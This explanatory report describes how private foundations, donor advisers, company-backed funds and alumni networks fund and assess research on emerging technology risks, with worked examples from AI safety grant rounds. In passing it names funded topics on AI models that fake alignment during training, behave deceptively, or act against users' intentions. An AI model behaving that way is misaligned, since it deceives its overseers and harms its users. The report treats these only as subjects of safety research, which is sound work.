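# How foundations, alumni networks and other private bodies fund and assess research on emerging technology risks

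## Who pays for research on technology risks, and how a grant is made

Private foundations, wealthy donors, professional societies and companies fund much of the research on the harm that new technologies might cause, mostly through grants, which recipients do not have to repay. The money goes to universities, research institutes, small charities and sometimes individual researchers. The research ranges from computer science and biology to law and ethics.

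An emerging technology risk is possible serious harm from a technology whose effects nobody yet knows well, such as advanced AI or engineered pathogens. *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (Rotolo, Hicks and Martin, 2015) reviews earlier definitions and defines "emerging" more exactly, by five attributes: radical novelty, relatively fast growth, a degree of coherence that persists over time, a potentially considerable effect on society and the economy, and uncertainty about how things will turn out. Because the large effect still lies in the future, a funder cannot measure it the way a road safety charity counts crashes. Funders of research on engineered pathogens, for example, must rely largely on arguments about an event that may never happen.

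### Why private bodies pay

Much of the case for outside funding is that a company pays for all of its safety research but shares the benefits. If it works out why AI systems fail under some condition, its competitors can read the answer and the public is safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for the most advanced AI, applies this standard economics of research to AI safety, meaning research and policy work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Because exploratory safety research has high upfront costs and its results also benefit others, firms probably supply too little of it. This is an inference from those features, and nobody has measured the shortfall. The argument supports public grants, which the paper treats as essential, at least as much as private ones.

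The people a product harms are often not the company's customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of fake intimate images, which harm the people depicted, and adds that companies have even less reason to spend on preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A firm that does spend heavily on safety may fall behind a faster rival. But competition does not always reduce safety spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build on it. In this modelled market, the competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the provider may invest too little because it does not receive the full benefit of its spending. If that is right, the funding gap is mainly in safety work on the underlying models.

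One reason for foundations to fund risk research, even though governments already fund science, is that public money reaches a technology long before it reaches the risks. In the Wilson Center's *The Promise of Nanotechnology*, the scientist Andrew Maynard put risk research at "a small fraction" of the nearly $10 billion that governments and industry were spending each year on commercial applications. Philanthropy New York's *Alfred P. Sloan Foundation Funding Spurs Federal Synthetic Biology Research* (2015) reports that the US government put about $820 million into synthetic biology between 2008 and 2014, with less than 1 per cent of federal funding going to risk research. Both estimates come from projects at the Wilson Center, a Washington policy institute, that foundations were paying to study these risks, so the people making the estimates had some interest in finding a gap. The estimates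 also measure how much money went to risk research rather than when it began, although there is some evidence of a late start in synthetic biology.

### Kinds of funder

Private funders differ in whose money they spend and in who has the last word on it.

| Kind of funder | Whose money | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-donor foundation | One person, couple or family | The foundation's staff and board | Schmidt Sciences |
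| Donor adviser | Several donors, each with a separate purse | Each donor, on the adviser's recommendation | Longview Philanthropy |
| Pooled fund | Many donors, mixed together | The fund's managers | Astralis Foundation |
| Membership or alumni body | The body's own budget, or its members' gifts | Committees or members | Society of Actuaries |
| Company-backed fund | Companies in the industry | An industry body, or a manager it appoints | Frontier Model Forum AI Safety Fund |

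The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for applicants and donors kept by the grant-making platform Manifund, describes four of the five examples. Eric and Wendy Schmidt finance Schmidt Sciences, which mostly supports academic research. Longview designs giving strategies for people who can give at least $1 million a year. It moves most of its money through recommendations but also runs some funds. Astralis pools gifts from "well over a dozen donors", none of them dominant, and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

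The Society of Actuaries, a professional body for people who calculate insurance and pension risks, works through committees. Under its call for proposals for the *19th Annual Emerging Risk Survey*, an oversight group recommends a proposal, a research committee makes the final recommendation, and the society's leadership approves it. The society has also sought university partners for *SOA Research Institute / University Partnerships for Artificial Intelligence Topics*, which includes research on managing AI risks. An alumni network similarly relies on its own members, the past students, fellows or grantees of a programme, to give, receive or recommend support.

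The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, set up its company-backed AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund at first, but announced its own closure in June 2025. The Forum has managed the fund directly since then, so the industry body now runs a fund for research on its own members' products. By November 2026 the fund appeared to be winding down.

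These categories overlap. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and by far the biggest funder of AI safety, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, but it also advises other donors. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn have both financed the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which computes its grants from several evaluators' estimates using a method called the S-process. A dozen funders can therefore depend on a much smaller number of wealthy donors.

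Funders differ in who does the daily work. In a large foundation, a programme officer finds, investigates and recommends grants in one field. Manifund also uses regrantors, who each have a budget to award on their own judgement.

### One grant, from call to report

Suppose a computer scientist wanted $100,000 to employ a postdoctoral researcher for a year to study how AI systems behave in unfamiliar settings, and she applied to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 AI safety competition. The institute, a charity founded in 2014 to steer technology away from large-scale risks, published detailed rules for the competition.

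An applicant may first learn of a grant through a request for proposals (RFP), a published invitation to apply for money on stated subjects and terms. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, and larger sums for research centres. It excluded work on making AI more capable. It also generally excluded work that an ordinary science agency or a company would readily fund, because the institute wanted to support research that would otherwise not happen. Calls on other technologies set similar limits. Carnegie Corporation of New York, for example, offered up to $500,000 over at most 24 months for projects on emerging technologies and nuclear weapons.

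The Future of Life Institute released its call for applications on 22 January, according to its *Grants Timeline* (2015). Applicants had until 1 March to send a short application, which funders often call an expression of interest. It consisted of a summary of 300 to 500 words, a budget note of at most 200 words, and a CV. A panel could then turn down an unsuitable idea before anyone had written fifteen pages about it.

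The panel liked hers, and around 21 March she received an invitation to submit a full proposal of up to fifteen pages, with a detailed budget and a list of all other funding that she and her senior colleagues held or had applied for. Such a list helps a funder judge what would happen without the grant (the counterfactual), including whether someone else would pay.

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the funder's own account of its part in the institute's grant competition, records that finalists heard that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing, because a long proposal is a lot of work for a modest sum. They stayed, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds, and Open Philanthropy thought the pressure on budgets might have contributed.

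Outside experts reviewed the full proposals in confidence. In late June, a panel of scientists met to rank them by expected impact per dollar, and the panel could also trim budgets. Open Philanthropy had by then offered to add money to the round, and its representatives concentrated on the proposals that would be funded only if it added enough. They were judging marginal value, the good expected from the next dollar, which usually falls as a project receives more.

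The institute announced its choices on 1 July, but legally these were only recommendations. The money was in a donor-advised fund, an account from which a charity makes gifts on someone else's recommendation. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation held the account.

Checks and paperwork then took two months. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015), grants went to the researcher's institution, which passed the money on. Universities usually keep a share for buildings and administration, known as indirect costs or overhead, and the institute capped this at 15 per cent. If that means 15 per cent on top of the research costs, a $100,000 grant leaves about $87,000 for the research. At a rate of 50 per cent, it would leave about $67,000. Some applicants did not know whether or when to negotiate the cap with their universities. The Society of Actuaries generally pays no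 university overhead, according to its *Research Proposal Requests* policy.

A researcher without a university affiliation would have needed another organisation to receive the money. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that does this for groups without charitable status. It receives the grant, keeps the accounts and is accountable to the funder for the spending, often for a fee. The institute offered to suggest organisations that could administer a grant.

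Her grant paid for one project, whereas general support goes to a whole organisation, which can choose whether to spend it on salaries, rent or new work. The funder may still have a use in mind. Open Philanthropy, for example, recommended $100,000 in general support for the Future of Life Institute but expected most of it to help run a call for research on AI risk.

The money for the 2015 projects was due on 1 September, a little over seven months after the call. Grantees then had to send the institute yearly reports on their work and spending. For multi-year projects, a committee used these reports to decide whether to stop, cut, continue or increase the funding.

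Many grants don't go through all of these steps. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin asks for one to three pages and a CV, and aims to respond within 21 days. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees through its own research, a practice called proactive sourcing, so many of them never respond to a call for proposals.

### Three early programmes

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation was paying for work on biological risks by 2001, when it funded a National Academy of Sciences study of biotechnology research and terrorism (Olsiewski, 2009). From 2005 to 2014 it ran a programme on synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological systems from DNA. According to the foundation's *Synthetic Biology*, the programme's grants totalled nearly $10 million and were meant to help the field identify risks, work through the ethics and develop options for governance. Grantees included the J. Craig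 Venter Institute, which produced a report on governing synthetic genomics in 2007; the Hastings Center, which studied the ethics; and the Wilson Center, which looked for gaps in regulation.

President Obama asked his bioethics commission to review synthetic biology in May 2010, five years after Sloan's programme began. Many Sloan grantees were among the three dozen guests who spoke to the commission. The foundation says they influenced its report, which is plausible because they had already worked on the subject for years when the government wanted advice. The federal government spent less than 1 per cent of $820 million, or under $8.2 million, on risk research in seven years, so Sloan may have spent more over its programme's decade. The comparison is rough, since much of Sloan's money went to ethics and public discussion, which a count of risk research might leave out.

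Funding for research on nanotechnology's risks followed a similar course. On 27 April 2005 the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Wilson Center announced the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, with $3 million over two years to help businesses, governments and the public anticipate health and environmental effects (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2005). Governments and industry were then investing more than $8 billion a year in the technology worldwide. Pew's contribution came to about two cents for every $100 of that, too little to pay for much laboratory toxicology. The project concentrated on reports, seminars, surveys, testimony to Congress and a public inventory of consumer products that contained nanomaterials. The inventory had nearly 400 entries by the time Pew added another $3 million in March 2007 (Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, *Project Press Releases*).

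David Rejeski directed the nanotechnology project and was also on the staff of the Sloan-funded Synthetic Biology Project, according to a review of that project's eight years (Wilson Center, 2016). Some of the expertise that one foundation paid for was evidently useful to the next. Both foundations have since stopped funding work in these fields.

Sloan and Pew put much of their money into a few institutions, while the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition funded many small teams. The competition followed a conference in Puerto Rico, an open letter from AI researchers, and then a $10 million gift from Elon Musk for research on keeping AI beneficial. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reported nearly 300 applicants and 37 awards worth about $7 million, which is a success rate of roughly one in eight and an average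 award of about $190,000. The winners included projects on teaching AI systems what people prefer, a study of human control over autonomous weapons, and a policy research centre shared between Oxford and Cambridge. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later gave the total as $6.5 million. Since renewal depended on each year's report, some of the promised money may never have been paid.

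Musk's share of the round was $6 million, payable at $2 million a year for three years, which made it hard to spend in full on shorter projects. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. It thought the extra projects would very probably have got nothing from this round otherwise, but that some of the winners were fairly likely to have been able to raise money elsewhere. It went ahead partly because this was the first formal call for proposals in the field, and it did not want good researchers who were rejected to feel that AI safety was a waste of their time. Deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems, was somewhat under-represented among the winners, a gap that looks larger now than it did then. Open Philanthropy suspected that the withdrawals between the rounds were part of the reason.

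## How funders find proposals: open calls, targeted calls and their own searches

A funder can keep an application form open to anyone, publish a request for proposals on subjects it has chosen, or search for people itself. Large funders often combine these methods. The choice affects who gets money, because a researcher who knows nobody at a foundation can still fill in a form but can't ensure that its staff will think of her when they search.

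In AI safety, most of the money now comes from funders without a general application form. Manifund's estimates for thirteen funders total about $1.85 billion for 2026, and the six that take general applications account for about $142 million of that, or 8 per cent. The estimates are rough, and they count some money twice because funders give to each other. Coefficient Giving, which accounts for more than half of the total, is not one of the six, but it publishes some calls and one of its teams takes general applications.

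### Standing open applications

With a standing application, the funder describes its interests broadly and people can apply at any time. Staff read applications as they arrive, ask questions, and decide whether to fund them. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026, works this way. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) argues that an open form brings in projects nobody thought to ask for, and predicts that these will be "a meaningful share" of the fund's best grants. The fund had published none of its grants by 1 November 2026, so this prediction is hard to check.

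The forms tend to be short and the grants fairly small, as these programmes in Manifund's digest show.

| Programme | Usual grant | Time to apply | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | 15 minutes | 5 days on average |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | 45 minutes | 12 days on average |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | 45 minutes | About 4 weeks |
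| Manifund's Falcon Fund | $25,000 to $150,000 | Not stated | About a week |
| Transformative AI Fund | $10,000 to $150,000 | Not stated | 6 to 8 weeks, sometimes longer |

BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation for AI safety, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026, excluding its Seed Grants. The average grant was about $7,200. A large foundation would struggle to put so many small grants through its usual checks. Coefficient Giving in effect passed this work to BlueDot in September 2026, when it handed over its programme for people changing careers, along with a grant to support it.

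An open application form lets in beginners, people without an institution, and ideas that no funder had planned for, but it misses people who never hear of it. The funder also has little control over the subjects or the number of applications, and when too many arrive, all applicants wait longer for a decision.

### The 2025 call for technical AI safety research

A request for proposals gives the funder more control. The largest recent example in AI safety came from Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (The Next Web, 2026). In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical research and planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months, or substantially more if the applications were good enough. The launch post, *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* (2025), described the call as partly an experiment to measure demand for funding.

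Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) listed 21 research areas in five groups:

- Five areas involved adversarial testing, in which one team tries to make an AI system behave safely and another looks for inputs that make it fail. Robust unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model so that nobody can recover it, was also in this group.
- Another five covered sophisticated misbehaviour, such as a model that pretends to share its developers' aims during training and then pursues a different goal in use.
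- Seven concerned model transparency, the attempt to predict or change a system's behaviour by examining its internal workings.
- Two sought more general theories and methods for predicting behaviour, including estimates of how often a model will do something too rare to show up in ordinary tests.
- The last two were conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to controlling systems far more capable than people.

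Open Philanthropy marked eight areas as favourites and warned that it would set a high bar for three others, including both areas in the last group. It said that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew and was not a ranking of the most important research. In any targeted call, a good idea can miss out because nobody on the funder's staff knows the area well enough to list it, although Open Philanthropy did expect to fund some work outside the 21 areas.

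The application began with a 300-word expression of interest. Applicants could send several, and Open Philanthropy encouraged people to apply even if they had barely thought about the subject or weren't sure they would accept a grant. It handled applications as they came in and expected to reply within two weeks.

Successful applicants then sent their research plans, timetable, budget and details of their organisation. For a small grant, these documents and a short video call were usually enough. For a larger one, staff wanted to discuss their main doubts further. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million, and the money could pay for anything from computing bills to a new research institute. Open Philanthropy paid only after legal checks.

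The first version of the call aimed for a decision within roughly two months of the application. The later version, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025), counted the two months from the full proposal instead, which gave staff more time. Applications closed on 15 April, a little under ten weeks after the call opened, but the form stayed open until 15 July for people whom staff had asked to revise their ideas and resubmit. Newcomers could still apply during those three months, but faced a higher bar and slower replies because most of the staff had moved on to later stages.

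Coefficient does not seem to have published the call's total payout or a full list of winners, but some individual grants are public. Two appear in the records of Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Mellon University* (2025) lists $584,108 over two years for work on robust unlearning, led by two professors. Good Ventures' *Michigan State University* lists $484,000 over two years for professors at three universities and three graduate students working on the same subject. TDAI (2025), a data research institute at Ohio State University, reported two more grants to the university. One is for a study of AI agents that operate a computer and may act against a user's intentions even when the user's request is harmless.

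Robust unlearning was not one of the eight favoured areas, so applicants working on other topics had a chance. Four grants are too few to say much more about the round. All four went to universities, but universities announce their awards, and any small charities or independent researchers that also received grants may not have done so.

The team's overall spending gives only a loose upper limit on what the call spent. Coefficient Giving's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025), a hiring notice from late that year, gives figures of $40 million for technical AI safety in 2024 and more than $130 million expected for 2025. The 2025 figure also includes general support for established organisations and projects the team started itself. If the call spent its planned $40 million, it made up less than a third of the grants expected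 that year.

According to the same notice, the call drew more promising proposals than the team's three grantmakers had time to investigate, so they had to "aggressively triage" them. Each grantmaker was responsible for more than $43 million on average. The team hoped that with more staff it could reopen the call, perhaps permanently. A year later, Manifund's list of Coefficient's open calls included none for technical research, which suggests the call had not reopened.

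### Calls from Schmidt Sciences and Carnegie

Schmidt Sciences does not accept unsolicited proposals for AI safety, so researchers have to wait for a call that fits their work. In 2026, its call on the science of trustworthy AI closed on 17 May, and its call on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, closed on 26 May. The interpretability call offered $300,000 to $1 million for methods to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in large language models, according to TDAI's *Event Recap*, a summary of a funding session for Ohio State staff. A third call, run jointly with Google DeepMind and others, closed in August and covered the safety of interacting AI systems.

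Schmidt planned to decide on the first two calls during the summer. Manifund notes that Schmidt had announced no winners by 1 November, more than five months after the deadlines. Some applicants may have had private replies, but any who hadn't would have found it hard to hire anyone or plan the academic year.

Sessions like the one at Ohio State help academics hear about calls that an independent researcher might miss. They may also lead several funders to the same people. Huan Sun, the computer scientist who received Ohio State's two grants from the Open Philanthropy call, also shares a $500,000 Schmidt grant for AI safety research with two colleagues. Both funders may have recognised strong work, or they may have advertised to the same small group.

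Calls outside AI safety can have much stricter entry rules. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025), published on 22 January, invited research on how new technologies affect the risk of nuclear war, especially in space, AI, cyberspace and quantum technology. Projects were to examine whether these technologies weaken nuclear deterrence, make a crisis more or less likely, or help or hinder future arms control agreements. Carnegie planned five to seven grants of up to $500,000 each, with a total of up to $2.5 million.

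Only think tanks, university centres and independent non-governmental organisations based in the United States could apply. Foreign organisations could take part as partners, but individuals could not apply. Each institution could submit at most two ideas, so a large university might have to hold an internal contest first. Carnegie preferred organisations it was not already funding and strongly encouraged projects led by early- or mid-career people, which worked against funders' common tendency to return to people they know.

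Applicants had a little over five weeks to send a concept note of up to 1,000 words and a page of biographies. Carnegie would contact finalists by 15 May, up to eleven weeks after the deadline, and only then ask for full proposals. Open Philanthropy's two-week replies look much faster, but a single deadline lets a funder with a fixed sum compare all the ideas before spending anything. It is unclear whom Carnegie chose, since its page for the call lists no winners.

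### Why Coefficient closed its governance call

Coefficient Giving ran a separate call on AI governance, meaning the laws, company policies and international agreements that could keep AI safe. Its *Request for Proposals* named six subjects, including technical methods for enforcing rules, legal frameworks and the policies of AI companies. The funder originally hoped to keep the call open indefinitely, which would have made it a mix of a targeted call and a standing application.

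Coefficient intended its first form to take no more than an hour. It expected to answer most applicants within a week and hoped to answer everyone within three. Applicants rejected at this stage usually got no feedback. A full proposal took another two to six hours, and applicants then waited up to three weeks. After that, a member of staff investigated the project and worked on the plan and budget with the applicant. With the applicant's permission, Coefficient could show a strong proposal to more than 20 other donors.

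Coefficient closed the call on 25 January 2026 because it wanted its staff to spend more time finding and filling gaps it considered critical, which left less time for reading applications. It was not short of money and expected to give more for AI governance in 2026 than before.

Coefficient believed that people were not applying to do the work it most wanted done. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (lukeprog, 2025), posted on a forum for Coefficient eight weeks before the call closed, argued that perhaps most of the activities that would help had no significant project behind them, mainly because funders received no promising applications. Its examples included policy work in important countries that other projects had neglected, and better specifications of how AI models should behave.

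A funder that takes this view can try to recruit the applicants it lacks. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post from Coefficient's AI staff, describes how the staff first identify a gap, such as the lack of a credible scorecard for AI companies or of enough specialised outside auditors. They then look for a strong founder, persuade that person to take on the project, and help to set it up quickly. This takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications or renewing old grants. According to the post, the team had to close a call, apparently the one on governance, to make room for this work.

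One commenter, who had sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that it was so hard to find good uses for money. The fund hires temporary evaluators, who investigate for a month or two and direct millions of dollars. The commenter also named five existing organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well.

A member of Coefficient's staff replied that organisations can have unfilled budgets for several reasons. Some wanted money from other donors so that they didn't depend on Coefficient. Some would do good with the next dollar, but less than Coefficient required. Others were waiting for a review that the staff had no time to carry out. The staff member also argued that the Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly responds to applications, whereas Coefficient wanted new employees partly to develop strategy and search for founders.

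The disagreement depends on whether a new organisation in an empty field does more good than the existing organisations that staff could have reviewed in the same time. The post reports "strong success" with founder searches but gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how well they work. Even if they do, some applicants turned away by the closed call might have done well too.

### Project Tailwind and funders that rarely take proposals

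In September 2026 Coefficient Giving opened *Project Tailwind*, a public call for people to start ambitious AI safety organisations, with a published list of initiatives it wants. Alongside the public form, Coefficient also uses talent scouts, pays a bounty for successful referrals, contacts possible founders directly, and holds pitch days and workshops with other organisations.

According to Manifund, grants for a new venture start at $200,000 to $2 million, then rise to $2 million to $20 million, and can exceed $200 million for an organisation ready to expand. There is no deadline, but Coefficient may stop accepting submissions if too many arrive. Software removes submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or appear to be AI-generated.

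Tailwind founders have to build an institution and will often have to leave a job to do it, whereas the professors at Carnegie Mellon and Michigan State in the earlier calls could keep their jobs while taking on a two-year project. The governance call had discouraged proposals for new organisations with several broad aims, on the grounds that a narrow start was safer.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), which announced Tailwind, expects many suitable founders to come from the leading AI companies. These people know the technology, but someone outside the industry may be less likely to hear from a scout. Coefficient can move quickly once it has found someone it trusts. According to the announcement, it approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He is setting up an institute to interest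 leading mathematicians in AI safety. As a Fields Medallist, Tsimerman was unusually easy to check, so his case is a poor guide to how long an unknown founder would wait.

Some funders, such as the Astralis Foundation, do not take unsolicited requests, although people can email Astralis with ideas. By August 2026 it had raised more than $60 million that year and planned to reach about $100 million by December. In its first 18 months it had given over $30 million to more than 15 grantees, so a typical grant was probably around $2 million. Because it makes so few grants and focuses on particular needs in Asia and Europe, it would reject almost everyone who applied through an open form.

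Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit that planned to give up to $100 million in 2026 across all its causes, also finds most of its grantees through its own research. Anyone may email a proposal, but Macroscopic doesn't answer most of them. Applicants may find this more frustrating than a clear refusal to take proposals, since they can spend time writing one and never learn whether anyone considered it.

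### What an open round costs applicants

Closed funders save applicants a lot of wasted work. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed under Manifund, held an open round with $1 million from the donor Anton Makiievskyi. Manifund gives the results:

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Applications | 581 |
| Screened out | 143 |
| Endorsed by reviewers | 91 |
| Funded | 33 |

About one application in eighteen succeeded, and the average grant was roughly $30,000. If each application took five hours, applicants spent about 2,900 hours, or around a year and a half of one person's full-time work. About 2,740 of those hours went into unsuccessful applications. At $50 an hour, the full 2,900 hours would be worth about $145,000, nearly 15 per cent of the money awarded.

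The five-hour figure is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Coefficient's governance call would have taken three to seven hours to complete both stages, so five is plausible for a full proposal. If the form were as short as BlueDot's, which takes 45 minutes, 581 people would have spent only about 440 hours.

A short first stage could save much of this time. If all 581 applicants had spent one hour on an expression of interest, and only the 91 whom reviewers endorsed had spent another four hours on a full proposal, the total would have been about 945 hours, a third as much. But the reviewers would have had less information when they made the first cut, and might have picked a different 91.

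Lightcone Commons is a newer platform on which several donors and evaluators share one process. It imports applications from grantmaking.ai, Manifund and the former Long-Term Future Fund, so an applicant whom one funder rejects can reach others without starting again.

The grantmaking.ai round ran out of money, and at least 58 projects that its reviewers had endorsed received none. Funding 58 grants of average size would have cost about $1.8 million more. Coefficient has the opposite problem, because its staff don't have time to investigate enough grants to use all its money. A large funder that trusts the reviewers could presumably get some value from the reviews a small open round has already done.

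### Whom a closed search misses

The drawbacks of a closed search are harder to measure. A funder that runs an open call can at least count the applicants it rejected, but nobody keeps a list of the capable people a funder never thought to contact. A closed search can therefore look efficient while missing many of them.

Funders' own searches seem most likely to miss newcomers. When Open Philanthropy published its 2025 call, it noted that many researchers had recently moved into AI safety from other fields and done valuable work. A search that relies on reputation within AI safety would probably find such people only after someone else had taken the first risk on them. The same goes for people in countries where the funder has few contacts.

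Which proposals a funder finds also depends heavily on whom its staff already know. A commenter on Coefficient's hiring post pointed out that the recent graduates it had successfully hired as grantmakers had all attended Harvard or Oxford. This concerns only a few employees and isn't direct evidence of who gets grants, but people who search through their own contacts are likely to find others with similar backgrounds. Tailwind's scouts and referral bounties should reach more people, although a referral still requires knowing someone who takes part.

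A closed search can miss ideas as well as people. If a funder's staff choose which gap to fill, design the project and recruit the founder, they may never see a proposal from someone who thinks they chose the wrong gap. An open application form lets that person say so, if someone at the funder has time to read the application.

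## Alumni networks, scholarly institutes and professional societies as funders

A funder can reach people it has taught or funded before without a search, and it already knows something about how they work. Funding through an alumni network therefore falls between using an open application form and running a closed search. The network's members can be donors, applicants or recommenders.

Alumni donors give to a research fund, often at their old university, and may have no part in choosing the projects. Alumni can also be applicants, when a funder favours people who have been through one of its programmes or funds only them. Alumni recommenders tell the funder whom to trust, either informally or on a selection committee. *Regranting in 2026* (2026), a post in favour of regrantors, argues for using such people because their contacts reveal opportunities that a foundation's staff would miss.

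### What a funder learns from teaching someone

A funder that doesn't know an applicant has to rely on her written proposal to judge whether she can do the work. A tutor who taught her on a course has already seen whether she finishes what she starts and how she takes criticism. A funder that gave her an earlier fellowship has her final report and knows whether she spent the money as agreed. The funder still has to judge whether her new idea is any good, so past contact can replace the part of a proposal about the person more easily than the part about the project.

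BlueDot Impact relied on this kind of knowledge when it began making small grants. Its 2024 scheme, *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*, was open only to current course participants and facilitators. Participants finished a set curriculum and then did a project of their choice. BlueDot expected to give most successful applicants between £50 and £1,000 for costs such as computing time. The form usually took less than 15 minutes, and BlueDot aimed to reply within two working days. It needed little paperwork partly because the sums were small and it reimbursed only spending it had already approved.

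BlueDot later funded projects in stages instead of asking for a longer proposal. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* offered $50 to $100 for a first experiment and up to $500 once the participant had promising results, and required a separate application each time. A participant whose project needed $500 might spend $80 on a first test, show BlueDot the result and then apply for the other $420. If the test failed, BlueDot would have lost $80 and would probably have learned more about the idea than it could have from several pages of forecasts.

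BlueDot Impact's larger grants for people changing careers give some idea of what a funder needs when it doesn't know the applicant. In April 2026, its *Career Transition Grants* were for course participants, alumni, facilitators and active community members, who sent a proposal of one or two pages. BlueDot arranged a call if it wanted to know more. By November it had opened the programme to outsiders. Under the new rules, applicants provide samples of their work, milestones, a budget and an explanation of how the work could reduce catastrophic risk. Staff interview selected applicants and may consult an expert or contact a reference.

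Much of the new material helps BlueDot judge whether a stranger can carry out her plan, which it would often already know about a former student. But BlueDot may also have added checks because the programme had grown, so the change is only suggestive.

A course is also a narrow test, since someone who speaks well in a discussion group may work poorly alone for six months. Staff may find it harder to refuse a former student than a stranger. A week of shared work gives a funder better evidence about people who want to start an organisation. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* lists an Incubator Week in San Francisco, in which possible co-founders spend five days trying out a venture together, with all expenses paid and up to $200,000 in funding available.

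### Mozilla's grants to its former fellows

The Mozilla Foundation, the charity behind the Firefox browser, started its first fellowship programme in 2011. Mozilla's *Alumni*, a wiki page about its past fellows and award-holders, traces its alumni programme to an evaluation in the summer of 2020. Alumni wanted to stay connected with Mozilla, which had no formal programme for this. Mozilla hired its first alumni officer in July 2022 and announced Alumni Connection Grants in 2023.

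*Are you an alum with a project or idea for connecting with fellow alumni* (2023), the foundation's first call, offered grants of $3,000 to $15,000 from a planned pool of $75,000. Only alumni could apply, as individuals, teams or organisations. A staff committee that included at least one alum read the initial applications and invited successful applicants to submit full ones. Applications opened on 11 September and grants were to begin in December, a long wait by BlueDot's standards for sums of this size.

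In January 2024 the Mozilla Foundation (2024) announced 13 grantees, who shared $175,000, more than twice what Mozilla had planned to give. The awards ranged from $6,000 to $15,000 and averaged about $13,500.

Most of the projects aimed to bring people together or continue earlier joint work. Petra Molnar, who had written a report on border technologies as a Mozilla fellow, planned a discussion between alumni and refugees studying the same subject. Fieke Jansen planned three conversations about the environmental and social effects of internet infrastructure. The four makers of an online game about algorithmic bias wanted to assess what it had achieved, update its website and meet in person for the first time since releasing it in 2019.

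Only about four of the 13 projects dealt directly with AI: the game, an event in the Amazon to produce a policy brief, a network for teachers of AI, and a collection of Black women's stories that developers could use to train AI assistants. Other grantees worked on surveillance in Chicago schools, digital security for East African charities, and a platform for families searching for disappeared relatives in Mexico. These projects mostly concern harm from technology already in use, and few of them are research in the usual sense. Mozilla's round is good evidence of how an alumni call works but adds little to research on emerging technology risks.

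Mozilla opened another round on 4 September 2024, when *Mozilla Opens Call for Alumni Connection Grant Applications* (2024) announced a pool of $150,000. Projects could now last up to 12 months. The detailed call, Mozilla Foundation's *Alumni Connection Grants*, asked applicants to help answer questions about the network itself, including how to support alumni at different stages of a project or career. Alumni who had applied in the first round a year earlier joined staff on the selection committee and recommended applicants for grants. They understood what a small award could achieve, but may have known some of the applicants.

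The foundation has since moved on. Mozilla Foundation's *What We Fund* lists the alumni grants among its past programmes.

### How BlueDot Impact's grants grew

In early 2026 BlueDot Impact reported that it had made 77 rapid grants, averaging about $650 and totaling a little over $50,000. They went mostly to course participants and facilitators doing technical AI safety research. Most of the grants paid for computing time and access to AI models, so that recipients could test models, train small ones or repeat published safety research. The total was about the same as a single grant at the low end of the usual range in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call.

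BlueDot thought some of its best grants had paid for other things, so it widened the scheme to include events and community building. It also raised the maximum grant to $10,000. Its staff had sometimes approached people already doing useful work and suggested they apply. The application form takes only 15 minutes, but BlueDot had evidently found that some good candidates would not apply unless asked.

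Opportunities for Youth (2026), a site that advertises funding, reported at least 88 rapid grants on 22 April 2026. By 23 November, BlueDot Impact's *Grants* listed 1,359 rapid grants and three other programmes. The averages in the table are the totals divided by the number of grants.

| Programme | What it pays for | Time to a decision | Grants made | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Grants | Projects, events, travel or time to explore an idea | About 5 days | 1,359 | $4.3 million | $3,200 |
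| Career Transition Grants | A full-time move into AI safety or biosecurity | About 2 weeks | 84 | $5.3 million | $63,000 |
| Media Grants | Journalism and other coverage of AI and biological risks | About 4 weeks | 11 | $803,000 | $73,000 |
| Seed Grants | The first 6 to 12 months of a new project or organisation | About 4 weeks | 19 | $1.5 million | $79,000 |

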